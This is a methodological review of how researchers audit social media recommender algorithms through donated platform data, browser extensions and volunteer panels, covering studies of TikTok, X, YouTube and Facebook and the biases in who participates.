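According to *Software*, a page by D3I, the Dutch project that maintains Port, the tool originally handled only the donation itself, and researchers also needed help with consent forms, instructions and hosting. The developers have since built Port into a larger platform called Next. Other tools collect less, such as Dona, which handles private messages and keeps the time and length of each one but never sends its text. Zhao and colleagues point out that this is enough to study who writes to whom and how often, but not to tell support from hostility.

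### What the files contain and lack

Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, compared the viewing histories that three platforms supplied in late 2024:

| | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | About six months | At most two weeks | Since the user joined |
| Time of viewing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Link to the video | Yes | No | Yes |
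| Title | No | No | Yes |
| Author | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ads marked as ads | No | Yes | Yes |

The period that the records cover varies. Wedel and Ohme give three months as typical for TikTok and seven days for Instagram, while the Dutch adolescents' records covered an average of 3.6 years. In that study, TikTok's in-app download was temporarily faulty. A formal GDPR request produced a fuller file, but it took much longer and the file was often too large to process.

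How much a viewing history reveals about a recommender depends on how the platform presents its videos. TikTok plays one video after another, and its history includes videos that the user swiped past within seconds, so it is close to a full record of the feed. YouTube's homepage offers many videos at once, and the history omits those the user doesn't open. If a user opens one of 20 videos on the homepage, an auditor can't tell from the history whether the other 19 were extremist.

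The files also don't record why a platform showed something. None of the three gave the criteria advertisers had used to target the user. TikTok and Instagram listed the interests they had inferred, but not how these affected the feed. A TikTok entry consisting of a link and a time doesn't show whether the video came from the For You page, the feed of followed accounts, a search or a friend's message.

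Researchers have to look up a video's page to find out what it was about, and many pages have disappeared by the time they look. *SILC* (2026), a study of video delivery that used histories from 100 TikTok users, could retrieve details for only 2.65 million of 3.9 million videos. The missing videos are unlikely to be a random sample, since platforms delete videos that break their rules. For example, a donor might have seen 10,000 videos, 300 of them harmful. If 1,500 have since disappeared, including half the harmful ones, the researcher will find 150 harmful videos among the remaining 8,500 and report a rate of 1.8% instead of 3%.

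### An early study of 347 TikTok users

Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, collected 9.2 million video views from 347 people. They recruited through Twitter and Facebook in early 2022, paying $5 for a viewing history and usually $1 for each further type of data. They were looking for Americans, but 52% of the participants were in Africa, perhaps because the payment was worth more there.

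TikTok's file recorded when each video started but not how long the person watched it, so the researchers estimated viewing time from the gap before the next video. If one video started at 12:00:00 and the next at 12:00:12, that counted as 12 seconds of viewing, or 30% of a 40-second video. Long gaps probably meant the person had put the phone down. The researchers used a statistical model to separate views from breaks, and treated any gap over 105 seconds as a break.

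By this estimate, people watched 45% of videos to the end. The proportion barely changed over 120 days of use, although the researchers had expected it to rise as TikTok learned people's tastes. People did spend more time on TikTok, rising from an average of 29 minutes on the first day to more than 50 minutes after 120 days, and they liked a growing share of the videos. Zannettou and colleagues suggest two explanations for the flat completion rate, but a viewing history can't show which is right. Predicting which short videos people will finish may be hard, or TikTok may deliberately mix in videos that people will skip, to keep them coming back.

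The growth in use may not be typical of new TikTok users. "Day one" was the first day in the donated file, which may not have been the person's first day on the app. The study also accepted only people who were still using TikTok and had at least three months of history. This excluded people who had tried it and lost interest, so average use among all new users probably rose less.

About 10% of views were of videos from accounts the person already followed. This share stayed the same while the average number of followed accounts grew from 40 to 350, which suggests that TikTok limits such videos. Some of these views may have come from the separate feed for followed accounts, so the share on the For You page may have been even lower.

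Paying for files also attracted cheats. The researchers compared every pair of viewing histories and found 31 duplicates or near-duplicates that people submitted under different email addresses. Paying for these would have cost $571. The researchers found no sign of invented histories. In every donation, at least 70% of the links led to a real video that was still online, and dead links are common in genuine files too.

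### Mental health videos and a German election

The Washington Post collected viewing histories from nearly 900 American TikTok users, covering 14.8 million videos, and the Philadelphia Inquirer published the results in *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025). The Post's journalists sorted the videos by keywords in the transcripts and on-screen text. For each mental health video, they counted the other mental health videos among the 50 the user saw before it and the 50 the user saw after it. They then averaged the change between the two counts, separately for videos that users watched almost to the end and for those they skipped.

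Watching a video on a topic raised the number of videos on that topic that followed, and skipping one lowered it. If watching added 0.22 videos and skipping removed 0.10, for example, it would take 2.2 skips to undo one viewing. The Post found that ratio for mental health, compared with 1.3 for cats or politics, and concluded that mental health videos are "stickier". TikTok called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how its recommender works.

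Comparing each person's feed before and after a video removes lasting differences between people, but not day-to-day changes in a person's interests. Someone who has just begun to wonder about having ADHD may watch one video to the end and then watch several more or search for the topic. The later videos in their feed would partly reflect this burst of interest, but the before-and-after comparison would count them all as effects of the first video. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* avoided this problem by using cloned accounts and controlling what each one did next.

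*Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users* (Wedel, Pfiffner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 624 viewing histories to find out what users saw before the federal election of February 2025. News organisations helped recruit the participants, who received a summary of their own viewing in return. Political videos made up an average of 5% of what participants saw in the two months before the vote, and traditional news about 1%. The researchers found no clear evidence that TikTok favoured extreme or right-wing content. Most of the political videos matched the participants' preferences.

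The newspaper Stuttgarter Zeitung, a partner in the project, reported a lower political share of 3.7%, but it counted only videos with a political hashtag. The 5% figure also included videos that referred to a party in other ways. Bruns (2025), in *TikTok Users' Encounters with Political Content during the 2025 German Federal Election*, reports from a conference talk on the study that videos from official party accounts appeared roughly in line with how participants planned to vote, but the far-right AfD was considerably more prominent in videos by others that referred to a party.

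Around 80% of the donors supported the Greens or the Left Party. The study is therefore good evidence about the feeds of left-leaning users, which had received little study before, but weak evidence about what TikTok shows right-leaning users. It also can't separate TikTok's choices from those of its users, many of whom followed party accounts.

### Comparing the files with a log

Zannettou and colleagues noticed that likes were missing for the same two months in every participant's file. They suspected a fault at TikTok and suggested a test in which researchers perform known actions on a platform, request the file and compare it with what they did.

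Karnam and colleagues carried out such a test on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube between October and December 2024. On each platform, a program operated a test account through nearly 30 sessions by controlling the mouse and keyboard. In each session it played 20 to 25 short videos for 15 to 60 seconds each and liked some at random. The researchers kept their own log by saving all the traffic between the browser and the platform. They then requested the account's files weekly from Instagram and TikTok and monthly from YouTube.

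TikTok's files contained every video and every like, and YouTube's contained 99.5% of the videos. Instagram's included everything from the home feed but none of the videos watched in the separate feed for reels, its short videos. The files did include likes on those videos, so a researcher studying reels would have found likes with no record of the video being watched.

Some records also disappeared between requests. YouTube's third file lacked 12% of the entries in its first. Most of the missing entries were ads, and the rest were videos no longer on the platform. This is worse for an audit than a dead link, because a researcher who receives only the later file cannot tell that the person ever saw the video. On Instagram, 6% of likes disappeared between two requests, and the viewing history for the same account covered from 6 to 13 days.

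The researchers also paid 80 people in eight countries to donate their files, though the ten in India could not provide TikTok data because the app is banned there. Among 49 people who had used TikTok for at least 450 days, some received about 180 days of history and others about 455. Both lengths occurred in Germany and in France. Studies that pool such files need to cut them to the same period. Otherwise, people with longer histories will count for more, and their older videos will be more likely to have disappeared.

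Karnam and colleagues rate TikTok's files as the most reliable of the three, but they tested only one account per platform. Mosnar and colleagues began their audit only weeks later, and their TikTok files lacked most accounts' likes and follows. Both teams used the website, so TikTok either changed something in between or did not treat all accounts alike.

Real donors' files have had larger gaps. In the American field experiment, only 119 of the 466 TikTok files contained a viewing history. The researchers suggest that the other accounts may have been new or little used, privacy settings may have limited what TikTok kept, or the export may have failed. In the German election study, only 688 of 981 donations had a viewing history, apparently because TikTok changed the structure of its files during the collection. Facebook also changed its file structure during the second round of Wedel and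 Ohme's study, and their script could no longer read an unknown number of files.

### When the audited company writes the record

A donation study relies on the company under audit to record what it showed people, which can cause problems even if the company is honest. Instagram's missing reels may have been an oversight, but their absence would have hidden that feed from an audit as much as a deliberate omission would.

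Researchers can run their own test account alongside every donation study and compare its files with a log, as Karnam and colleagues did. A test from the previous year is not enough, because platforms change their files without warning. Several accounts would be better than one because TikTok's files differ so much between users, and at least some should use the phone app, as most donors do.

Researchers can also ask some donors to request their file twice. Entries for dates that both files cover should be identical, and any that disappear show what kind of content the record loses. In the Dutch study, repeated requests produced different data. Comparing donors' files also helps, because a gap on the same dates in every file suggests that the platform caused it rather than the users.

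Phones keep a partly independent record of app use. Wedel, in an overview of methods for the journal *Journalistica*, describes studies in which people donate their devices' usage statistics, such as Apple's Screen Time. If a phone recorded ten hours on TikTok in a week and the viewing history accounts for only four, something is probably missing. The two will never match exactly, because researchers can't measure how long someone watched the last video before a break. Screen Time also can't show which videos are missing. To identify them, researchers need a log of the content itself on the donor's device, which a browser extension can keep.

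All these checks compare the file with something the user did or saw, and they can't recover facts the platform never includes. For example, TikTok kept 10% of its American users on a recommender without a new safeguard. A user's viewing history could have listed every video correctly, but none of the types of data that Zannettou and colleagues found in TikTok's files would have shown which version of the recommender chose those videos.

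## Browser extensions, panels and volunteer testers

A browser extension is a small program that a user adds to a browser such as Chrome or Firefox. It can record a feed on the user's own computer, so researchers don't have to rely on the platform's account of what it showed. When the user opens X, the browser builds the page from X's code and data, and the extension reads the finished page. It identifies each post by the surrounding code and records the author, text and position in the feed. It then sends these to the researchers, usually with a random identifier in place of the user's name.

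Researchers have to decide when a post counts as seen. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit of news on X, used a browser extension that recorded tweets as they loaded into the visible part of the window. It also recorded the links in them and whether the user liked, retweeted or commented.

Feeds contain posts by participants' friends, who never agreed to take part, so researchers also need to remove private material. The Markup, an American news organisation, used software to strip the names of participants and their friends from the Facebook feeds it collected. According to The Markup's *Investigations and Tools*, no one saw the raw data, and the system deleted it after a month.

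Unlike a data download package, an extension can also record the videos that YouTube's homepage offered but the user never opened. However, it can't recover anything from before the user installed it, and it usually works only on desktop browsers, so it misses what people see on their phones.

### People browsing as usual

In the simplest design, participants install the software and browse as usual. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) used an extension called Horus to compare what people saw on Twitter with what the accounts they followed had posted. Volunteers heard about the project through newspapers, radio and Twitter advertisements, and received a report on the political diversity of their feeds. The analysis of accounts covered 463 people who used Twitter on a computer between 3 March and 6 April 2023.

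Horus could record only the tweets that reached the screen, so the researchers obtained the rest through Twitter's API. To keep this manageable, they limited it to the 42,000 accounts that at least two participants followed, out of 182,000. These accounts had written 90% of the tweets that participants saw from people they followed. The researchers then adapted the amplification ratio to a single user's feed:

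amplification = (tweets of one kind shown / (tweets of that kind published × share of all tweets shown) − 1) × 100%

Suppose the accounts a person follows publish 10,000 tweets in two weeks, 220 of them toxic, and 1,000 of the 10,000 appear on the person's screen. That is one tweet in ten, so a proportionate number of toxic tweets would be 22. If the extension recorded 33, the amplification would be 33/22 − 1, or 50%.

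In January and February 2023, Twitter amplified toxic tweets by 48.7% (95% interval 37.6% to 60.8%). It amplified tweets from accounts with fewer than 576 followers by 97.5%. Far-left participants saw 21.8% more tweets from the far-left accounts they followed than a proportionate share would have given them, while the 33 centre-right participants saw 23.8% fewer from accounts close to their own views. These figures exclude the roughly 37% of tweets from accounts the participants didn't follow, because there was no natural baseline for them.

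A score above zero doesn't necessarily come from Twitter's ranking. Someone who reads Twitter only in the evening would mostly see evening tweets even in a chronological feed. If people post more insults in the evening, this measure would show amplification of toxic tweets without any ranking. Bouchaud and colleagues compared whole fortnights because they wanted to count Twitter's preference for recent tweets as part of its curation, but a chronological feed favours recent tweets too.

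*How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (The Markup, 2021) describes Citizen Browser, a desktop application that more than 1,000 people connected to their Facebook accounts after giving their age, gender, race, location, education and politics. The Markup paid these participants through a survey company instead of relying on volunteers, and recruited replacements for those who dropped out. Between December 2020 and early March 2021, 2,601 people contributed data, according to The Living Library's *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer*.

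Citizen Browser collected data a few times a day whether or not the person was using Facebook, according to The Markup's *Launching Citizen Browser*. It therefore recorded what Facebook would have shown a real account at that moment, which its owner may never have seen. This gave The Markup regular samples even from people who rarely opened Facebook, but made the data less suitable for measuring what people read.

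After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, The Markup found that very few news stories about it had reached both the Trump voters and the Biden voters in its panel. Facebook's algorithm may have contributed to this, but the two groups also have different friends and follow different pages. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* (2021) warns against treating its comparisons between groups of panelists as proof of what Facebook was doing.

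### A study of values on X

A study published in August 2026 has the same limitation, although much of the coverage suggested otherwise. The technology site Engadget reported it under the headline *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026). Ragebait means posts designed to make people angry, but the researchers measured how well the values expressed in posts matched the values users said they held. They did not measure anger or divisiveness directly.

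For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. The researchers filled quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, although Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes the users as randomly selected. Participants completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. An extension collected their For You and Following feeds, and a language model labelled the values expressed in each post. The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the For You feed. They then recorded what participants liked, reposted and replied to over the next 24 hours.

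To compare two rankings of the 19 values, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are reversed and 0 if they are unrelated. The posts of followed accounts matched users' own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The values that X promoted matched less well:

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
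|---|---|---|
| Values X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts that clash with their values, and X treats the replies as a sign of interest and promotes more such posts. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. In an article republished by Stuff, three of the researchers call this weighting the "smoking gun".

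The paper is more cautious and presents the explanation as one that still needs a causal test. The evidence about replies is thin. The researchers had 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. The partisan gap could also arise without a feedback loop. X promoted posts about tradition and following rules, and even if it did so equally for everyone, the posts it promoted would still better match the values of whichever party cares more about those things. Epstein told Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might engage more often with posts they disagree with.

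The evidence for the gap looks stronger than the evidence for its explanation. In a replication, the correlation for what X promoted was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

### The same searches at the same time

Other projects give every participant the same task. *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018) analyses one such project, which ran before the German federal election of September 2017. Volunteers, many of whom heard about it through the news site Spiegel Online, installed an extension that searched Google and Google News for seven parties and nine leading politicians. The extension ran all 16 searches every four hours if the browser was open, or when the user next opened it, and sent the first page of results to the researchers.

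The extension had 4,384 installations, but a programming error gave everyone with the first Firefox version the same identification number. The researchers discarded those data, losing 34% of the links from Google Search. They also removed corrupted and mostly foreign-language results. This left 1,705 users of Google Search, with about 450 to 550 taking part on a typical weekday.

Krafft and colleagues compared every pair of people who had searched for the same name at the same scheduled time. A page had about nine ordinary results, not counting the news stories at the top. For politicians, two people shared an average of 7.2 to 8.1 links, so only one or two differed. For parties, they shared an average of 4.7 to 7.0, so two to four differed. The researchers call the differing links the "scope for personalization", because Google could have used them for politically tailored results.

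The remainder is roughly an upper limit on personalisation for these searches, since it includes noise and differences between places. Someone searching for the Greens in Berlin might get the page of the party's Berlin branch, while someone in Cologne might get the one for North Rhine-Westphalia. Local pages probably explain part of the difference between parties and politicians. The far-right AfD had the most similar results of any party and only six web domains in the results, whereas the Social Democrats had 1,043. But local branches can't be the whole explanation, because the Bavarian CSU had the least similar results by this measure with only 96 domains.

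The design had no duplicate accounts to measure noise. Pairs of fresh accounts like those in the Google study by Hannák and colleagues would have shown how many links differed for reasons unrelated to the user.

The automatic searches also affected what the researchers were measuring. There were enough of them to visibly raise the popularity of two of the politicians and the Greens as search terms on Google Trends. They also gave every volunteer the same recent search history, which could have made their results more alike. Krafft and colleagues expected little effect because the extension never clicked on a result, but they could not check. The findings apply only to searches for names. A query such as "is immigration too high" gives Google much more room to choose between political viewpoints.

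### Changing what people see or do

An extension can also change the page, so researchers can run experiments on a platform without the company's help. For example, they could test Epstein and colleagues' explanation by hiding the reply button from a randomly chosen half of participants. People who often reply on X differ from those who don't in their politics, tempers and the accounts they follow. Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average in these respects and in any others that nobody thought to measure. If X then promoted fewer clashing posts to the half without the button, the researchers could attribute the difference to the missing replies.

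Mozilla used random assignment to test whether YouTube users can get rid of recommendations they don't want. According to Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, 22,722 people took part through its RegretsReporter extension, which recorded almost 568 million recommended videos between December 2021 and June 2022. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and, according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, randomly assigned participants to five groups. In four of them, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the site's own signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In the control group, it sent nothing, and the consent notice had told participants that this might happen.

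The control group is essential because recommendations change by themselves. Mozilla found that videos similar to a rejected one became less common over time in every group, including the control group, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have overstated the buttons' effect.

Research assistants compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each pairing a rejected video with one that YouTube recommended later. If the two were too similar, they counted the recommendation as bad. Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing the video from the history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

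These percentages come from pairs that an early version of Mozilla's similarity model had picked out for review. A later model estimated that about 2.3% of all recommendations in the control group were bad. If the 43% reduction applied to all of them, the best button would lower this to about 1.3%. Recommendations from the rejected channel fell from about 0.4% to 0.1%. Mozilla calls the controls inadequate, while YouTube replied that the report ignored how its systems work, according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022). Randomisation shows that the buttons have an effect, but whether the effect is large enough depends on what a user means by pressing one, since a person who dislikes one horror video may still want others.

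The measured effects may also be somewhat too small, because the extension left YouTube's own buttons in place and people in the control group could still use them to send real feedback.

The study also shows how researchers can lose the benefit of randomisation during analysis. An additional group without the new button sent YouTube 37 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 80 among those who had it, but individuals varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Mozilla then left out everyone who had sent more than 50 pieces of feedback, and the difference (23 against 50) became significant. But the button could affect who passed that limit, so the remaining people were no longer comparable in the way the original groups were. The button probably increased feedback, but this test is weaker evidence than Mozilla suggests.

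### Reordering X without its help

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the feed itself, whereas Mozilla changed the signals that users sent. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, they used an extension to reorder people's X feeds as they loaded during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The extension showed the treatment group fewer of these posts in one experiment and more in the other. Each experiment had its own control group.

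The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans from two online panels. Of the 5,626 people who began the screening, 2,789 installed the extension and opened X. Many of the rest were using a phone or an unsupported browser. The extension scrolled through about 180 posts and accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. Of the 1,663 people who enrolled, 1,256 completed the ten days for $20.

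Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made these feelings about two points warmer than in the control group, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The researchers detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans. They measured the final effect the day after the experiment ended, so it may not have lasted.

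About a quarter of those who enrolled did not finish. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the comparison at the end would be biased if the more hostile feed had driven away the people it upset most. Researchers therefore need to report how many people left each group and whether those who left differed.

Random assignment supports conclusions only about what the researchers assigned. Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts affect how people feel, but they did not show how many such posts X's algorithm adds. To study the effect of X's ranking, researchers have to assign people to the ranked or the chronological feed. The extension in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* could do this by forcing X to display one or the other.

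Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, instead asked 4,965 American users of X to use a randomly assigned feed, either the ranked For You feed or the chronological Following feed, for seven weeks in 2023. They used an extension to collect the first 100 posts shown to participants. People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, but those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they stopped using that feed.

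## Who volunteers, and what their data leave out

Most people whom researchers ask for data never supply usable data. Some refuse, some agree and then give up, and some send unusable files. If the remaining participants see different content from everyone else, an audit can measure their feeds accurately and still be wrong about the platform's users as a whole.

### From invitation to usable data

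In *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) asked German Facebook users to donate two small files, one on their logins and one on the topics Facebook had inferred would interest them. Of 1,092 people who had completed a survey, 913 agreed to an unspecified extra task, 725 of these were willing to donate once they heard what the task was, and 345 donated. Only 41 people explained why they had failed to donate, and 83% of them reported a technical problem.

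The overall rate of 32% is above the usual upper limit of 25% given in *Can't Get Enough Data?* (Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues, 2025). Everyone in the Facebook study had already installed tracking software on at least one device for the same panel, so the people most protective of their data had probably dropped out before the study began.

TikTok files are harder to get. Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, offered up to $16 for one. They surveyed 1,590 TikTok users, of whom 430 signed up to donate, 187 took part and 107 supplied usable data. Some of the final losses occurred because the researchers required a viewing history to include at least 90 different days. This rule excludes occasional users, whose feeds may be less personalised.

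Studies that use browser extensions also lose participants. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used an extension in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* to test five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. They contacted more than 250,000 people through market research firms, and 17,095 installed the extension. The final sample was the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. The first survey received 16,823 responses and the last, in January 2025, received 3,739.

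The table adds three donation studies. Hase and Haim (2024), in *Can We Get Rid of Bias?*, asked members of a German online panel for data from four social media platforms. Wedel and Ohme's study is also from Germany. Keusch, Struminskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults*, asked Dutch people aged 50 and over for their phones' records of steps or distance travelled.

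| Study | Starting group | Agreed, signed up or installed | Supplied usable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keusch and colleagues, Facebook | 1,092 survey respondents | 66% | 32% |
| Wedel and Ohme, first round | 2,318 survey respondents | – | 13% |
| Hase and Haim, online panel | 2,039 survey respondents | 52% | 12% |
| Keusch and colleagues, older adults | 2,086 survey respondents | 29% | 12% |
| Yang and colleagues, TikTok | 1,590 survey respondents | 27% | 7% |
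| Stray and colleagues, extension | Over 250,000 people contacted | Under 7% | Under 4% |

The last row looks worst partly because it starts from first contact, whereas the others start from people who had already answered a survey.

People's stated willingness to donate data poorly predicts whether they will do it. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, asked people whether they would donate social media data in hypothetical situations, and nine months later invited the same people to a real study. The correlation between their answers and their behaviour was only 0.28. Attitudes predicted willingness better than demographic characteristics did, but the reverse was true for actual donation.

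### When low participation causes bias

A low participation rate doesn't make a result wrong by itself. The error also depends on how much participants differ from everyone else:

bias = share not taking part × (mean of participants − mean of the rest)

Suppose 5% of a platform's users take part in an audit, and 12% of what they see is political, compared with 8% for the other 95%. The true mean is 0.05 × 12 + 0.95 × 8 = 8.2%, so the audit overstates it by 3.8 points, which is 0.95 × (12 − 8). If 40% of users took part and the two means stayed the same, the bias would still be 2.4 points. But if 5% took part and the means were half a point apart, the bias would be less than half a point.

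Researchers rarely know the mean for people who refused, because they don't have those people's feeds, but they can compare the survey answers of donors and non-donors. In the Facebook study, Keusch and colleagues found no difference in how often the two groups used Facebook. In Hase and Haim's online panel, however, the proportion of frequent users of each platform was 8 to 11 percentage points higher among donors than among all survey respondents, and the proportion of left-leaning people was 8 points higher. The Facebook study accepted only people who used the site at least several times a month, which may have hidden a similar difference in use.

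Hase and Haim also recruited students in person. Some students told the interviewers that they wouldn't donate their data because they never used social media for news and considered the data unimportant. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests how a study of news on social media could miss the people who see the least news there.

### What weighting can correct

Weighting gives more influence to participants from underrepresented groups. In the Facebook panel that The Markup recruited in 2020, 16% of members had no education beyond high school, compared with 38% of US adults. Giving each of these members a weight of about 2.4 (38/16) and everyone else a weight of about 0.74 (62/84) would make the panel match the adult population on education. This removes the bias only if the less educated people who joined see much the same content as those who didn't.

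That assumption is harder to accept for politics. Trump voters made up 28% of the panel, or 31% of the members who had voted, although Trump won 46.9% of the vote. An analyst could count each of them one and a half times to compensate, but Trump voters who let a news organisation's software into their Facebook accounts may have followed different pages from those who refused. About 95% of the people The Markup approached did not join. The Markup attributes this to distrust and privacy concerns in one place and to unmet registration requirements in another, so it's unclear how many refused and how many lacked the right computer or browser.

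Weighting can't correct for a trait that researchers haven't measured. Suppose half the users in every age group distrust the platform. Political content makes up 12% of what they see and 8% of what other users see, so the true mean is 10%. If distrustful users are three times as likely to donate their data, they make up three quarters of donors, and the donors' mean is 11%. Weighting by age leaves this at 11%, because distrustful users are equally overrepresented in every age group. If the researchers had asked everyone in the initial survey about trust, they could weight by the answers and recover the true mean of 10%.

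Trust affects who donates. Among people willing to donate their Facebook data, each extra point of trust in Facebook on an 11-point scale lowered the probability of a successful donation by three percentage points, while each extra point of trust in researchers raised it by two. People who distrust Facebook may be curious about what it has stored about them. It is unknown whether they also see different content from people who trust it.

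Political skew can also remain after the usual demographic weighting. *Opting in but not Donating?* examined donations of Google searches during the 2025 German election. Voters for the Greens and the liberal FDP were more likely to complete the donation than other voters of the same age, gender and education, so weighting by those three characteristics would not have removed the difference.

### Phones and other untracked devices

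Desktop software misses people who have no computer and whatever its users do on their phones. According to Pew figures from 2019 that The Markup cites, 23% of Black and 25% of Hispanic households in the US relied on smartphones for internet access, compared with 12% of white households. A panel that requires a computer therefore underrepresents Black and Hispanic households. *Counting How the Seconds Count (2025)* narrowed its sample further, because its extension for studying TikTok worked only on Mac laptops. Most of its participants were aged 18 to 34.

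Even a perfectly representative group of participants would leave the second gap, because the extension doesn't record what they see on their phones. Suppose someone spends one hour on a laptop, where 20% of the feed is political, and three hours on a phone, where 5% is. The true figure across both devices is 8.75%, but the extension records 20%. Giving this person more or less weight doesn't correct the error, because it is in their own record.

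*Uncovering digital trace data biases* (Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 70% of members of commercial tracking panels in Spain, Portugal and Italy used a device or browser that the software did not cover. Simulations indicated that these gaps often substantially bias estimates of people's exposure to online media. The number and type of devices mattered more than personal characteristics, so asking participants which devices they own would be more useful here than asking their age.

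Experiments that leave participants' phones untracked probably underestimate effects. Stray and colleagues reordered people's feeds on computers, but their phone apps still showed the usual ranking. The new algorithms narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform used the algorithms on all devices. Donated files avoid this problem because platforms normally record an account's activity on every device.

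### Being watched and deleting records

People who know that researchers can see their screens may avoid embarrassing videos or arguments. This also changes what a personalised feed shows them later, since a participant who skips conspiracy videos will probably get fewer of them.

*How we browse (2021)* looked for such an effect in people's web browsing and found no significant change during the study. This is some evidence that people don't gradually relax or become more guarded, but someone who browsed differently from usual throughout the study would also have shown no change. A better test would compare each participant's browsing before and after installing the software, using the browser's saved history or a platform's own records. Donation has an advantage because people usually create the records before they hear of the study, though not in later rounds.

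Donors can still delete past records before submitting their data. In the first round of Wedel and Ohme's study, 40 of the 297 donors (13.5%) did so, mostly removing comments, searches, and lists of the accounts they followed or that followed them. People who edited a type of Facebook record deleted an average of 80% of it, compared with 26% on YouTube. Donors who deleted records in either round were younger on average than those who didn't (31 versus 38).

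None of the 49 TikTok donors in the first round deleted entries from their viewing history, probably because each entry contains only a link and a time. This is good news for audits of the feed, but with so few donors, the result is compatible with a true deletion rate of up to about 6%. Wedel and Ohme also counted a donation only if it contained a viewing history, so anyone who deleted the whole history may be missing from the figures. The missing searches are also a problem, because an auditor needs them to tell whether a video appeared after the user had searched for its topic.

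### Groups too small to study

Averages can hide harm that affects few people. If 1% of TikTok users see large amounts of self-harm content, a sample of 107 donors will contain about one of them and has a 34% chance of containing none. Finding 100 such people would take about 10,000 donors. At the donation rate Yang and colleagues achieved, researchers would have to survey about 150,000 users.

Recruiting directly from the group being studied is cheaper, but it can still yield too few people. Before the Georgia Senate elections of January 2021, The Markup recruited extra panel members in the state. According to *Launching Citizen Browser*, it had 58 by the end of December and received data from an average of 25 a day. About 29% of the Georgia panel, or about 17 people, was Black, so a daily comparison by race could have depended on the feeds of seven or eight Black members.

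Groups shrink further when a study asks people to donate data more than once. About two thirds of Wedel and Ohme's first-round donors did not donate again six months later. Only eight people donated TikTok data both times, far too few to show how feeds had changed for different kinds of user.

### What helps

Probability samples, in which researchers choose people at random from a known population, help at the first step. Keusch and colleagues used a panel drawn from the Dutch population register, and 89% of the older adults they invited completed the survey. But donors were healthier and more physically active than respondents as a whole, and the proportion with a high level of education was 17 percentage points higher. Random invitations can't stop people from selecting themselves at later steps, but they give researchers a sound starting group against which to measure the losses.

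Paying people has worked best for increasing the number of data donors, according to earlier studies that Hase and Haim cite. It is less clear that payment reduces bias, since it may only attract more people like those who would have donated anyway. Payment also attracted duplicate files in the TikTok study by Zannettou and colleagues.

Better explanations have mostly failed to increase donations. Keusch and colleagues told some Facebook users that donating would make their survey answers more valuable and others that refusing would make them less valuable, but the response did not differ. Hase and Haim found that neither an appeal to the benefits for society nor a personal report on media use increased donations or reduced bias. When they required students to accept one-to-one technical help, the donation rate fell from 24% to 19% or 16%, depending on the step at which they helped. The fall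 may be due to chance, because the student sample was smaller than planned, but Hase and Haim suggest that the compulsory help made donating harder. Showing older Dutch adults an example of the data they would share lowered their willingness to donate by five percentage points.

Privacy assurances have also done little to increase donation. *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data (2024)* found no direct relationship between showing people a privacy statement and their willingness to donate. In a Swiss experiment, *Trust by Context, Not by Design? (2026)*, 90% to 93% of participants donated data for a civic AI project under all four conditions, which left little room for any design to raise the rate. These figures exclude 79 of the 291 people who started, because they didn't finish the final survey.

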